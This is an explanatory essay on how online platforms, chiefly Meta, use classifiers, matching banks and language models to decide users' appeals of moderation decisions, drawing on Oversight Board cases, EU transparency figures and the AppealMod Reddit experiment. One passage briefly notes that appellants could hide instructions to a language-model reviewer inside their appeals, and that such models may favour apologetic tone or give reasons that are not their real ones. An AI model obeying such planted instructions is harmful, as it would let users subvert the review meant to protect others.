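# Using automated systems to decide appeals of automated decisions

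## What is being appealed, and why platforms automate the answer

An appeal on an online platform is a user's request that the company reconsider a decision against them, such as removing a post, rejecting a product listing or closing an account. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which gives users a right to such appeals, calls them complaints. On large platforms, software makes most of the initial decisions. Increasingly, it also sorts the appeals, and it decides some of them without a person looking at the case. The user fills in a form and gets an answer either way, but whether they had a real chance of overturning the decision depends on how the appeal was handled.

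In November 2023 an Instagram user posted a video that appeared to show the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. Meta, which owns Instagram, automatically removed it under its rule on violent and graphic content. The user appealed, and Meta's software rejected the appeal too. According to the Oversight Board (2024), an outside panel that Meta set up to review its decisions, the appeal was rejected solely because Meta's classifiers had indicated "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rule. No human reviewed the video at either stage. Meta restored it behind a warning screen after the Board selected the case. The rule already allowed some footage of violent death behind such a screen, so deciding the appeal required a judgement about whether this video qualified.

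Score reuse means rejecting an appeal because the classifier was confident the first time, without considering new information. It can be very quick. Jasmine Ault, of Toronto, lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts in September 2026, one of them 20 years old. Within minutes of appealing, she learned that her case was closed and that she could not appeal again, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on Canadian press reports. Meta has not explained how it decided, but a person is unlikely to have reviewed 20 years of account history in a few minutes.

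### How software makes the initial decision

A classifier is a model that takes an item (a photo, a comment, a whole account) and outputs a confidence score, which estimates how likely the item is to break a given rule. The platform sets a threshold, and the system acts without human review on items that score above it. With a threshold of 0.90, the system removes a post that scores 0.93, while one that scores 0.85 stays up or goes to a human reviewer. If the platform lowers the threshold to 0.80, the system removes both.

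Meta lowered its threshold for violent and graphic content after the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023, and two months later had still not restored the earlier level. The lower threshold caught more violating posts but also made mistaken removals more likely, as the Oversight Board pointed out. A decision therefore depends on both the model's score and the company's choice about which mistakes it would rather make. The score also reflects only the information the model had when it produced it. If the model missed that a video was news, using the same score on appeal will repeat the mistake.

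Matching instead compares new uploads with a bank of items that the platform has already judged to break its rules. Meta typically removes anything identical or nearly identical to a banked item, according to its *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the EU in the first half of that year. The new post is not judged afresh, so one wrong entry in the bank leads to the removal of every copy, whoever posted it and for whatever reason. An appeal about any single copy is therefore really a challenge to the entry. During the Gaza conflict, Meta was worried about over-enforcement and stopped issuing strikes, the penalty marks that can add up to a suspended account, for removals that came from its matching banks.

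Meta also uses rate limits, which stop accounts from acting faster than a person plausibly would. Together, these tools made 81% of the 23.8 million removals of ordinary (unpaid) content on Facebook in the EU in those six months, and 97% of the 108.7 million account closures. They made over 99% of the spam removals but only 11% of those for violence and incitement, which can be hard to identify because a threat and a joke can use the same words.

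### What an appeal is for

Appeals are meant to correct errors. *User Appeals*, a guide from TSPA, the professional association for people who run moderation, adds that they let affected users be heard and show the platform how well users understand its rules. The guide says appellants are worth listening to because deliberate rule-breakers seldom appeal. This is less true when appealing takes a single click, because many more people then appeal with weak cases.

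An appeal can also produce an explanation of the decision. In Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), the legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman count justifying decisions and making them understandable among the purposes of human review, along with fixing mistakes. They doubt that review serves the user's dignity when a badly paid worker on the other side of the world only glances at the case.

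An appeal can serve one of these purposes and fail another. The journalist Elvin (2026), in *Instagram thinks I'm doing meth*, describes how Instagram restricted her account for promoting drug use. She could not see the offending post until she had appealed. The form offered a short list of explanations: she had not known the rule, she had a right to free speech, or such posts were acceptable in her region. It had no option to deny having done it. She chose the explanation about her region. About four hours later Instagram released the post, which turned out to be a 2017 joke about menthol crystals and blocked sinuses. The appeal corrected the error, but Elvin had given a defence she did not believe for a post she had not seen. Ault got no correction, and Meta never told her which rule her Facebook account had broken.

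Meta also uses appeals to check its automated tools. After launching a tool, it monitors how many appeals the tool's actions attract and how often they succeed, and engineers may investigate if the figures look abnormal. This check is less reliable when the appeal system reuses the classifier's confidence scores. If the classifier gives wrong decisions high scores and the appeal system rejects appeals because of those scores, the success rate stays low and the tool appears to be working.

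### Four ways to answer an appeal

People and software can divide the work in four ways.

| Arrangement | What people do | Does a person examine the case? |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides | Read the case and choose the outcome | Yes |
| A person decides with machine help | Choose the outcome after software has ranked the case, highlighted parts of it or suggested an answer | Yes |
| A machine decides under human supervision | Set thresholds, audit samples, watch error rates | Only if the case falls into a sample |
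| A machine decides alone | Nothing, once the system is running | No |

Only the top two rows involve human review, meaning that a person examines the individual case and has the power to change the outcome. Even then, a reviewer who sees the machine's suggestion and has a few seconds per case may simply agree with it, so the machine in effect makes the decision. Researchers call this tendency to defer to software "automation bias", and the Verfassungsblog essay warns that heavier workloads will produce more rubber-stamping.

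Users can't easily tell whether humans supervise an automated system. Meta audits random samples of its algorithms' decisions, and it had people adjusting thresholds during the Gaza conflict, but nobody looked at the Al-Shifa video. Supervision may improve later decisions, but it doesn't help a person whose case is outside the sample unless the company reopens old decisions. Whether humans supervise the system still matters legally, because the Digital Services Act does not allow platforms to decide complaints solely by automated means.

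### How many appeals there are

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users in the EU appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems in roughly the first two years of the Act, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms and conditions, so very few appeals are about illegality. Appellants are usually disputing a rule that the company wrote, interprets and can change.

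More detailed figures exist for the second half of 2025. The first reports on a common template were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 45.3 million complaints with disclosed outcomes in the very large platforms' reports. The platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of these cases, though the rate varied very widely between services. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose their outcomes.

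The two totals are roughly consistent, since 165 million over two years averages about 41 million per half-year. The platforms' own figures are of the same order of magnitude. The categories in Meta's Facebook report for the first half of 2025 add up to about 10.5 million complaints, including some about Instagram advertising and some from people who had reported a post and wanted it removed. Maynard's figures for the following half-year total 15.3 million for Facebook and Instagram combined. All these figures are self-reported, and services define a complaint differently, so the totals indicate little more than orders of magnitude.

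The reversal rate also differs from the error rate, because platforms sometimes restore a post that did break a rule, and many people with a good case never appeal. On Facebook, the number of complaints about removed posts was about a tenth of the number of removals.

### Could people answer them all?

Evelyn Douek, a law scholar at Stanford, has argued that even the fraction of decisions that users appeal would overload "anything but an impractically large workforce" (quoted in the Verfassungsblog essay). Platforms' EU reports now allow a rough test of that claim.

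At two minutes each, 45.3 million complaints take 1.51 million hours. If a full-time reviewer spends 800 hours of a half-year deciding cases, which is about 31 hours a week with no holidays, the work needs about 1,900 reviewers. Two minutes is enough to look at a photo and its caption, but not to read a long thread, check what a slang word means locally or go through an account's history, so the table also gives figures for ten minutes each. The last column adds the complaints to Google Search.

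| Time per complaint | Reviewers for 45.3 million | Reviewers for 63.1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1,900 | 2,600 |
| 10 minutes | 9,400 | 13,200 |

Those reviewers would be spread across all the reporting platforms. Meta alone listed 7,932 reviewers working in official EU languages in mid-2025, plus around 4,600 who handle material that can be reviewed without knowing a particular language, such as nudity. Reviewing Facebook's and Instagram's 15.3 million complaints would take about 640 people at two minutes per complaint and 3,200 at ten. This comparison somewhat overstates Meta's capacity to handle these complaints, because about 5,200 of the 7,932 work in Spanish or Portuguese, where its teams cover the whole world, and because these people already have other reviewing to do. Still, the numbers are not unrealistic for companies of this size.

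The calculation leaves out a lot, and most of it would raise the figure. It treats reviewers as interchangeable, but hiring more German reviewers would not help with Maltese content. Meta had one reviewer for Maltese, three each for Estonian and Latvian, and none for Irish. Maltese also had the highest share of automated Facebook removals that Meta later reversed, at 24.7%, compared with 5.9% for Slovenian.

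It also assumes that appeals arrive evenly. They surely bunch up when a classifier breaks or a war begins, so a workforce sized for the average falls behind just when the cases are hardest. Outside the EU, every further group of users as large as the EU's, appealing at the same rate, would require the same number of reviewers again. New reviewers need training, and someone has to check their work. Hiring thousands more of them would also put more people in a harmful job, which a headcount doesn't show. The Verfassungsblog essay describes the work as fast, stressful, poorly paid and closely watched, and to some extent psychologically taxing by its nature. If appeals became worth making, more people would make them, and platforms would need still more reviewers.

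Reviewers could settle many complaints in batches, such as those about duplicates or spam accounts, and would not have to spend ten minutes on every hidden comment. Griffin and Stallman oppose human review of every complaint, but support it for people who lose access to a platform altogether, except in cases such as spam and duplicate accounts. Facebook received 3.8 million complaints about closed accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025. Spending ten minutes on each, including spam, would occupy about 800 reviewers.

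As a claim about headcount in the EU, Douek's is too strong, because platforms there can afford brief human review of every complaint and longer review of the gravest ones. Worldwide, at ten minutes a case, with every language covered and spare capacity for a crisis, "impractical" begins to seem fair. But the main argument of *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) is that reviewing posts one by one yields "accountability theatre", because the decisions that matter most are made earlier, in the design of the system. After the threshold was lowered in October 2023, for example, any number of reviewers could have restored wrongly removed videos one at a time while the system kept removing more. Adding staff does not answer that objection, although the objection does little to help a person whose video is still down.

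Automation lets platforms answer appeals faster and with a smaller payroll. Meta took a median of 0.9 hours to decide complaints from the owners of posts or accounts across Facebook and Instagram. It took a median of 9.2 hours to act on notices of illegal content on Facebook, which people review by hand. Differences in difficulty may explain part of that gap, but it is what one would expect if software were closing many of the complaints. Instagram also rations human review. Its help pages have warned users that it prioritises some appeals for human review, that an answer may take up to 90 days, and that a request may close before anyone reviews it.

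TSPA advises caution in automating appeals, since they are the safety net for errors made elsewhere and offer less data to train a model on. According to its guide, automation in appeals is often limited to setting priorities, deciding the cases with the least impact on users and turning away people who have abused the system. Closing an account has a significant impact on the user, yet Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban at Meta is often through more AI.

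## How an automated appeal is processed

An appeal can pass through eight steps between the user's click and the platform's answer. Platforms combine these steps differently and publish little about them, so the table is a composite. An appeal that no person sees usually ends in automatic closure, score reuse or machine re-review.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Intake form | The user's request and any explanation | A record of the appeal |
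| Eligibility and duplicate checks | The record, the account, earlier appeals | An accepted appeal or a refusal |
| Triage | Accepted appeals, with data on stakes and urgency | A ranked queue |
| Automatic closure | An appeal that nobody has reviewed | No change to the initial decision |
| Score reuse | The classifier's confidence score | A rejection |
| Machine re-review | The rule, the post, perhaps the user's argument | A new decision, sometimes with reasons |
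| Notice | The result | A message to the user |
| Correction | Reversed decisions | A repaired matching bank, threshold or model |

### What the form lets the user say

The later steps can only use what the intake form collects. On the Oversight Board's recommendation, Meta gave people who appeal hate speech removals a way to explain what they meant. In February 2024 it received more than seven million such appeals, and eight in ten appellants used the option, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024). About a third of them chose "it was a joke", and a fifth said they had wanted to raise awareness. Classifiers often miss this kind of context, but people who did post hate speech can also claim they were joking. The Board does not say how often the explanation changed the outcome.

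Fixed options are easy for software to process, but they don't work for people whose answer isn't on the list, such as Elvin, who had no way to deny promoting drugs. A free-text box solves that problem, though a person or a program then has to read the text. The Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*, from June 2026, includes a chance for users to give written reasons among its principles for account bans.

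### AppealMod: a longer form as a filter

A form can also reduce the number of appeals. Atreja, Im and colleagues tested this in *AppealMod* (2023) on r/pics, a Reddit photo-sharing community with over 29 million members. Reddit's volunteer moderators told the researchers that a banned user could appeal with a single sentence, while the moderator had to read through the user's history, ask questions and sometimes put up with abuse.

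AppealMod is a bot that answers a banned user's first message with a link to a form. The form asks users which rule led to the ban, what they did and why, and how they might behave differently in future. It then shows them five comments and asks which ones the community should allow. The bot hides the appeal from the moderators until the user finishes the form, then puts it at the top of the moderators' inbox with a summary of the answers, and a moderator decides.

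In a three-week pilot, 11 of the 34 users who completed the form said they didn't know why they had been banned, although the reason was in the ban message. The researchers then made users copy the reason into the form before answering anything else.

The main experiment ran for four months in 2022. The system randomly assigned 880 appellants either to Reddit's usual process or to AppealMod.

| | Usual process | AppealMod |
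|---|---|---|
| Users who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals moderators could see | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Toxic appeals moderators could see | 58 | 5 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |

The form took a median of just under five minutes to complete, and 70% of users gave up. Those who finished were more likely to get a reply, because moderators answered 80% of the appeals they could see, compared with 60% under the usual process. Moderators granted nearly as many appeals as before while reading less than a third as many, and they asked to use AppealMod for every ban appeal.

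It is less clear whether the form also deterred people with good cases. The difference between 48 and 42 successful appeals could easily be chance (p = 0.547), but the experiment was too small to rule out a serious loss. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from 5.5 percentage points lower under AppealMod to 2.5 points higher. Moderators granted 11% of appeals under the usual process, so a 5.5-point drop would have halved the success rate.

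The similar totals could also hide the loss of good appeals that never reached moderators. One moderator said that answers showing awareness of the rules and a willingness to follow them were enough to lift a ban. If such answers persuaded moderators to grant appeals they would otherwise have refused, those extra grants may have offset the loss.

To see who dropped out, Atreja and colleagues trained a simple model on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict, from the wording of the first message, whether moderators would grant the appeal. A ten-point rise in the predicted chance of success raised the odds of completing the form by 40%. This is decent evidence that the friction mostly deterred weaker appeals, at least by the moderators' standards. But the moderators favoured apologetic users, so a model trained on their decisions may give a low score to innocent people, who have no reason to apologise.

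The paper's data don't fully support its conclusion that the users who gave up were insincere or toxic. Of the 311 who abandoned their appeals, 52 had sent a toxic first message, and no moderator judged any of the abandoned appeals. Some probably came from spam bots, and others may have come from people who struggled with a form in English, a possibility the researchers raise. Having moderators review a random sample of these appeals would test the conclusion much better.

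The questions also suit users asking for a second chance better than those who say the ban was a mistake. Users can deny the offence in the open text, but a question about how they will behave differently implies that they committed it. A ban from r/pics is fairly mild, because banned users can still look at the pictures. People who lose a whole Facebook account would probably tolerate a longer form, but those who abandoned it would lose more.

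Some researchers want to make appealing easier instead. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how platforms use language models against abuse, describes chatbots that handle the first stage of an appeal. The user explains or argues their case in conversation, and the software summarises it for a human reviewer. A chatbot could ask what a slang word meant or which part of the decision the user disputes, which would help people who don't know what a reviewer needs to know. It would also make weak appeals easier to file. The survey gives no measured results for appeals, so it doesn't show which effect would be larger.

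### Eligibility, duplicates and triage

Before anyone considers the merits, software checks that there is a decision to appeal, that the user may appeal it and that they have not already used their appeal. AppealMod's bot, for example, ignored people who were not banned and accepted one form per user. The records behind such checks can be wrong. In AppealMod's pilot, 4 of the 88 ban messages gave no reason because of a bug in another moderation tool. The researchers changed the bot to send such cases straight to the moderators, since those users could not explain their conduct without knowing why they had been banned.

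A platform can safely merge repeat appeals from one user. When many users appeal about the same image, a reviewer should see their appeals together, because they may be evidence of a single mistake that is easier to spot across the group. Answering them one by one can also produce inconsistent results. When Meta removed copies of the same cartoon in Colombia, 210 people won their appeals and five lost. The answer to one appeal still shouldn't automatically settle the others, since someone may have posted the image with a threat in the caption.

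Triage then ranks the accepted appeals. A platform could rank them by how likely and how severe the violation is and how widely the post is spreading, which Meta's classifiers already take into account when deciding what to do with a post. But reach is a poor guide to importance. The copy of the Colombian cartoon that went to the Oversight Board had only three views when Meta removed it, but the same error was affecting many other users. A platform could also rank appeals by their predicted chance of success, using a model like the one in the AppealMod study. That would bring likely mistakes forward, but only the kinds that past reviewers recognised.

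A low rank matters most when the queue has a time limit. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Sudans Rapid Support Forces Video Captive* (2024) describes a Facebook post about a captive of the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group. Users reported the post shortly after it appeared, but Meta did not prioritise their reports for human review. One of these users appealed, but Meta closed the appeal without reviewing it.

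### Automatic closure

The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes one way an automated system can handle an appeal. An Instagram user reported an AI-generated nude image that resembled an Indian public figure. Nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it. The user appealed the decision to leave the image up, and the system closed the appeal too. Meta removed the image only after the Board selected the case.

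Meta told the Board that its system can close a report if the technology has not found a high likelihood of a violation and nobody has reviewed the report within 48 hours. The rule covers every type of violation except child sexual abuse material. The outcome of a report therefore depends partly on how busy the reviewers are, even when the post and the policy stay the same.

The rule also favours the classifier's initial assessment. If the classifier missed a post, that miss makes a user's report of the post more likely to be closed. Reusing scores similarly disadvantages users whose posts the classifier wrongly removed.

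Alongside this case, the Board decided another about an AI-generated nude image that resembled an American public figure. Meta's matching system had removed the image, and the user who posted it appealed. The system automatically closed that appeal as well. The removal was correct, but automatic closure would also have left a mistaken removal in place.

Large platforms need to clear their queues, and the Oversight Board accepted that they rely on automation to do so. The Board considered whether Meta should exempt intimate images from automatic closure, since even 48 hours of exposure can do serious damage. It made no recommendation on closure because it did not know enough about how Meta uses it across other policies.

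### Score reuse and the Al-Shifa video

Meta's software removed the hospital video from Gaza while its thresholds were lowered, then rejected the appeal because of the video's score. The score left out much of the post's content. The video showed people, including children, lying lifeless or injured, and one child with a severe head wound. The caption, in Arabic and English, blamed the Israeli army for targeting the hospital and tagged news and human rights organisations.

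Meta's policy banned videos of people with visible internal organs outside medical settings. When Meta reviewed the video again, it could not tell whether any organs were visible, according to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision. Meta also said that even if they were, the video should have stayed up behind a warning screen, because the user had shared it to raise awareness. The classifier's confidence about what the video showed was therefore misplaced, and it did not settle whether the exception for raising awareness applied.

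The system also had too few possible outcomes. The Oversight Board noted that Meta's automated tools did not appear to be set up to put warning screens on graphic videos whose context condemned the violence. It was also unclear whether the tools could send such videos to a person. Meta restored the video before the end of November, but very few appellants can count on the Board picking their case. The Board also objected to Meta's exclusion of the video from recommendations.

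The Board's decision gives neither the video's score nor the score at which Meta rejects appeals automatically. The second number determines which appeals get another look. Suppose a platform lowers its removal threshold from 0.90 to 0.80. If it also automatically rejects every appeal against a post that scored above 0.80, nobody whose post the classifier removed can win. If it automatically rejects appeals only for posts that scored above 0.95, those between 0.80 and 0.95 get another look, including all the posts it removed only because it had lowered the threshold. The Al-Shifa video apparently scored high, so the platform might have removed it under the old threshold too. The Board said only that the lower threshold may have made things worse.

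The argument for score reuse is that nearly all these appeals would fail anyway, but a low error rate among removals doesn't establish this, because deliberate rule-breakers seldom appeal, according to TSPA's guide. Suppose the system removes 10,000 posts above some score, 100 of them wrongly, and half of the wronged users appeal, compared with 5% of the others. Then 50 of the 545 appeals, or 9%, should succeed, although only 1% of the removals were mistakes. The gap would be smaller with one-click appeals.

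### Re-review by a language model

A language model can consider more than a score. The platform gives it the text of the rule, the post with its caption and thread, and the user's argument, and asks for a decision with reasons. Changing the rule can be as simple as editing the text. Kath and colleagues give the example of Llama Guard, a Meta model for screening chatbot conversations, which can apply a new policy from its instructions without retraining.

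With the Al-Shifa video, such a model could have read the caption, identified the news organisations and chosen a warning screen, but the result would have depended largely on its instructions. The specific rule against visible organs had no exception for raising awareness, although the introduction to the same policy allowed graphic content for that purpose. Meta told its human reviewers to apply rules like this one literally. A language model with the same instruction could have read all the context and still upheld the removal.

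The survey describes several ways to make the model's reasoning more orderly. The model can identify who a post targets and what it implies before choosing a label, or compare each possible decision against written criteria. In another design, one model argues that the post breaks the rules, another argues that it doesn't, and a third decides. This design seems well suited to appeals, because often nobody argued the user's side in the initial decision.

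Language models have weaknesses of their own. Kath and colleagues report that a model can classify the same sentence as abusive or neutral depending on how the prompt is worded. They also cite evidence that a language model judging a chatbot's answer may rate it as safer if it contains an apology. Appeals contain many apologies, so a similar bias would favor tone over substance. Users could also attack the system by hiding instructions to the model in their appeals. One of the Reddit moderators in the AppealMod study expected people to work out which answers any automated system would accept and then give them.

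Written reasons are useful, but they may not be the real reasons, because a model can produce a plausible explanation for an answer it reached in some other way. Platforms can test whether the user's argument makes any difference by running the same case with the argument removed or replaced with a stronger one. If the outcome never changes across many cases, the argument is not affecting the model's decisions, even when the replies discuss it.

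Much of the survey's evidence comes from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are several generations old. Current models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but they can still repeat an error from the initial decision, especially if the same model made it.

### Summaries for human reviewers

The same software can prepare cases for a person instead of deciding them. It can condense a long thread or video transcript, quote the relevant part of the policy and mark passages that may break it. The survey's account of LLM-Mod, a system that reads a community's guidelines, supports this use, since the system was good at defining key terms and finding problematic passages but gave inconsistent final verdicts.

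A reviewer who works from a summary depends on what the software included. If it highlights only the passages that might break a rule, the summary leaves out whatever supports the user's appeal. In the Al-Shifa case, a summary that described the injuries but skipped the caption would have been accurate but badly misleading. Kath and colleagues also warn that fluent explanations lead moderators to accept wrong answers. One remedy they mention is to show a counter-argument beside the machine's explanation. Platforms could also show the user's own words next to the summary, which takes little effort and lets the reviewer check the summary against them.

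### What the user hears back

A useful notice gives the result, the rule and the reasons, and says whether a person or software decided and where the user can go next. The platform must also make sure that the user has had a chance to respond to the rule it finally relies on. If it changes the rule during the appeal, the user has argued against one that no longer matters. In the Colombian case, Meta first removed the cartoon under its policy on dangerous individuals and organisations, then upheld the removal on appeal under its policy on violence and incitement. Both decisions were wrong, and the user told the Board that they did not understand why the post had been removed.

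Meta told the Oversight Board in 2023 that it had finished introducing notices for users when automation had acted against their content, though the Board still wanted evidence. Users may not learn from these notices how Meta handled an appeal. The Board's 2026 principles ask companies to disclose the role of automation in reviews of disabled accounts. Many users had told the Board that even appeals about long-standing accounts seemed to get automatic decisions, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*.

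Users need the clearest notice when a platform closes their appeal automatically. As the Oversight Board pointed out, they may not know that the platform can close an appeal without reviewing it. Someone who believes a reviewer rejected their case may give up when they could have gone to an outside body.

### What should follow a reversal

When an appeal succeeds, the platform should restore the post and lift any penalty that came with its removal. It should then find out what caused the error and whether the same mistake affected other people, since most of them will not have appealed.

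The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) shows the problem with dealing only with the individual post. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon that parodied the crest of Colombia's national police and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta's matching system removed it because a human reviewer had mistakenly added the image to a bank of material from criminal organisations. Meta said two reviewers had to agree before an image entered such a bank, but this safeguard evidently failed.

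Reviewers sided with 210 of the 215 people who appealed removals of the image. The image stayed in the bank, so the system could keep removing copies even as reviewers restored them on appeal. An alarm alerted Meta's engineers around the time this user's post was removed. When the Board raised the case a month later, nobody had reviewed the image's entry in the bank, and it was unclear whether the engineers had told the teams who could fix it. Meta then reversed the remaining removals and the related penalties. It did not let the Board publish the total number of removals, so outsiders cannot tell how many people had a post removed but did not appeal.

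A platform can notice an error like this much sooner. If 30% of appeals normally succeed, as in the European Commission's figures, five successes in a row for the same image would happen by chance only about once in 400 times. That would be a good reason to suspend the entry and ask someone to check it. A very large bank would produce some false alarms, but each would need only a short review. Like Meta's checks on its classifiers, however, this method only works if each appeal is reviewed afresh.

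Meta later described a similar system, an "appeals circuit breaker" that some of its teams planned to adopt. It pauses enforcement against a group of matching items after a small number of successful appeals, if a large enough share of the appeals succeed. Reviewers can then move a harmless image to an "ignore" bank, which stops the system from removing it again. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, some established banks identified heavily appealed items within 48 hours for possible re-review. Meta would not promise one time limit for all its banks, because their uses differ. It also declined to publish how often each policy's banks contain mistakes, saying the figures could confuse people without more context. Without these figures, outsiders can't easily check whether the new safeguards work.

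A classifier's mistake is harder to repair, because there is no single entry to delete. For the Al-Shifa video, Meta added a copy to a bank that keeps identical videos up behind a warning screen. This protects other people who share that video, but not people who post their own footage of another strike. Preventing similar mistakes means changing the threshold or the model, or sending more cases to human reviewers.

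Meta's nudity classifier removed a Brazilian user's Instagram post about the symptoms of breast cancer, and missed the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese on the image. On the Oversight Board's advice, Meta improved how Instagram detects such context, including text within images. The Board reports that in one 30-day period in 2023, the improvements helped send to human review 2,500 posts that the system would previously have removed.

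## How Meta, YouTube and TikTok handle appeals

Meta says that people make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account. YouTube says that it reviews appeals manually, but has also admitted that AI helps to process them. TikTok's headline figures cover automated removals but don't show who decides the resulting appeals. Many users of Facebook, Instagram and YouTube believe that software rejected their appeals, and the reversal rates the companies publish can't show whether it did.

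### Meta during the pandemic

In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, had fewer people to review posts because of COVID-19. The company introduced policies that automatically closed some review jobs and kept open the ones that looked high-risk. It also stopped offering an appeal in some cases. The user in the Brazilian breast cancer case was able to appeal, but the Oversight Board noted that Facebook had said not all appeals would receive human review. According to a later Oversight Board decision, Facebook told another user that no appeal was available because of COVID-19, but then carried one out.

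The Board asked Facebook to let people appeal automated nudity removals to a human reviewer. In its 2021 reply, Facebook said human reviewers already handled most appeals and would see every nudity appeal unless the pandemic left the company short of staff. It promised only to keep assessing the balance between manual and automated review, and it defended using automation to re-review decisions.

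Meta's emergency COVID-19 measures were still in effect three years later. In May 2023 an Instagram user reported a cartoon meme that questioned whether the Holocaust had killed six million Jewish people. Meta left the meme up, and the user appealed. When the Oversight Board took the case, it found that Meta's system had closed the appeal under the COVID-19 policies. Human reviewers had cleared the meme twice since 2020, so a person might have got the appeal wrong too. The Board asked Meta to confirm publicly whether it had ended all the pandemic policies.

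### Meta's promise of March 2026

On March 19, 2026, Meta announced that AI would take over more of the work of enforcing its rules. The company would move to "AI-first enforcement" only once the new systems had consistently beaten the existing ones in tests. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says expert teams will still handle high-impact decisions, such as "making the final decision on appeals of account disablement".

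In a companion announcement, Meta (2026) used softer wording, saying that people would play "a key role" in its most critical decisions, including these appeals. That could include people who only supervise the system, whereas making the final decision requires considering the individual case.

Neither version covers appeals about individual posts. Going by Meta's EU figures for Facebook in the first half of 2025, well over half of complaints concern something other than a closed account. Meta could therefore fully keep its promise and still let software decide most appeals.

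Meta supported the change with early tests in which the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The systems also work in the languages of 98% of people online, while Meta previously covered about 80 languages. That could help speakers of Maltese, for whom Meta had a single reviewer. But the tests measured how well the systems find violations, and a system that does this well can still be bad at recognising when a user's explanation is true. Meta also plans to rely less on outside vendors for enforcement, which may leave fewer people to read appeals, though it says it will strengthen its own teams.

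### The Oversight Board's first account case

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published on June 4, was its first decision about the loss of a whole account. Meta had permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, mainly because of two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board upheld the ban but criticised Meta for missing the threats until the journalist complained to Meta employees she knew.

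This case did not involve an automated appeal. Meta's internal experts had reviewed the account, Meta itself referred the case to the Board, and the account holder made no statement. The Board learned about appeals mostly from the more than 750 public comments that met its terms for submission. Many people wrote that Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others had lost accounts after strangers broke into them. Some had opened new accounts just to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes access to support staff, and still got no useful help.

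Commenters also described Meta denying their appeals moments after they submitted them. The Board called these accounts anecdotal, and people with a grievance are the most likely to write in. The comment period closed on February 3, according to the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026), so the comments describe how Meta handled appeals before its March promise.

The Board responded that an appeal against a disabled account is not effective if the company reruns the same automated process, "expecting different results with the same inputs". Under this principle, a company cannot simply reuse the original score, but it can still automate the review if it changes the inputs by considering the user's written reasons, or changes the process by using a different model. The Board encouraged companies to use better AI for fuller reviews, and asked them to prioritise human review in "edge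 cases", especially where a single violation can lead to someone losing their account.

Software that picks out edge cases by looking for scores near the threshold will miss those in which the classifier was confident and wrong, like the Al-Shifa video.

Meta can disable an account for one post if the violation is very serious, and the appeal is then about that post. Otherwise, Meta disables an account when its strikes, which expire after a year, reach a threshold. An appeal against that kind of ban has to review whether the earlier strikes were correct, because software that only recounts them will reach the same total, including any strike Meta gave by mistake.

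For an appeal to succeed, the reviewer may also need a lesser penalty to impose instead of a ban. Meta does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. The only penalty it imposes before disabling an account is to stop the user from broadcasting live, which many people never do. A reviewer who thinks a permanent ban is too harsh therefore has few alternatives. The Board suggested making an account read-only for a set period.

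Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued guiding principles for the industry rather than formal recommendations. It asked platforms to publish how many accounts they disable and under which rules. Its list of statistics leaves out how many users appeal, how many win and how many appeals human reviewers decide, although outsiders would need those numbers to check whether companies follow the principle on appeals. The Board also cannot currently take appeals from people who have lost their accounts.

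Michael McConnell, a Board member, complained that bans were unexplained and that users often found the appeal process opaque or unavailable. In late July, Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) reported that Meta had said it would respond in two months. By early December, Meta did not appear to have published a response.

### Wrongful bans and press inquiries

Several users described failed appeals in The New York Times' *What Happened When Meta Used A.I. to Ban Accounts on Facebook* (July 21, 2026). They said Meta's technology had deleted their accounts by mistake and that they then had to rely on AI to recover the accounts.

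Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. In March, according to Notebookcheck, Meta flagged her accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception but never naming the post at fault. She appealed, and a week later Meta told her she had lost and could not ask for another review. A person could have read the appeal in that time, and it is unclear whether Meta decided it before or after promising that people would make the final decision.

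Constantin summarises Meta's March plan as having AI decide such appeals, but Meta had not announced that. A longer Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), distinguishes Meta's announcement that AI would decide more bans from the newspaper's report that AI was also handling the appeals. If that report is right, Meta may be breaking its promise, or its staff may be approving what the software recommends. Meta could settle the question by publishing how many of these appeals a person examined.

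Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesman, replied that the company's new moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that older tools had made all five of the bans the newspaper asked about. The reduction in mistakes is worthwhile if it holds for account bans, but the figure came without a definition of a mistake or a list of the rules it covers.

The reply is also about initial decisions. An appeal is supposed to catch an old tool's mistakes, so the age of the tool does not explain why an appeal like Hanson's failed.

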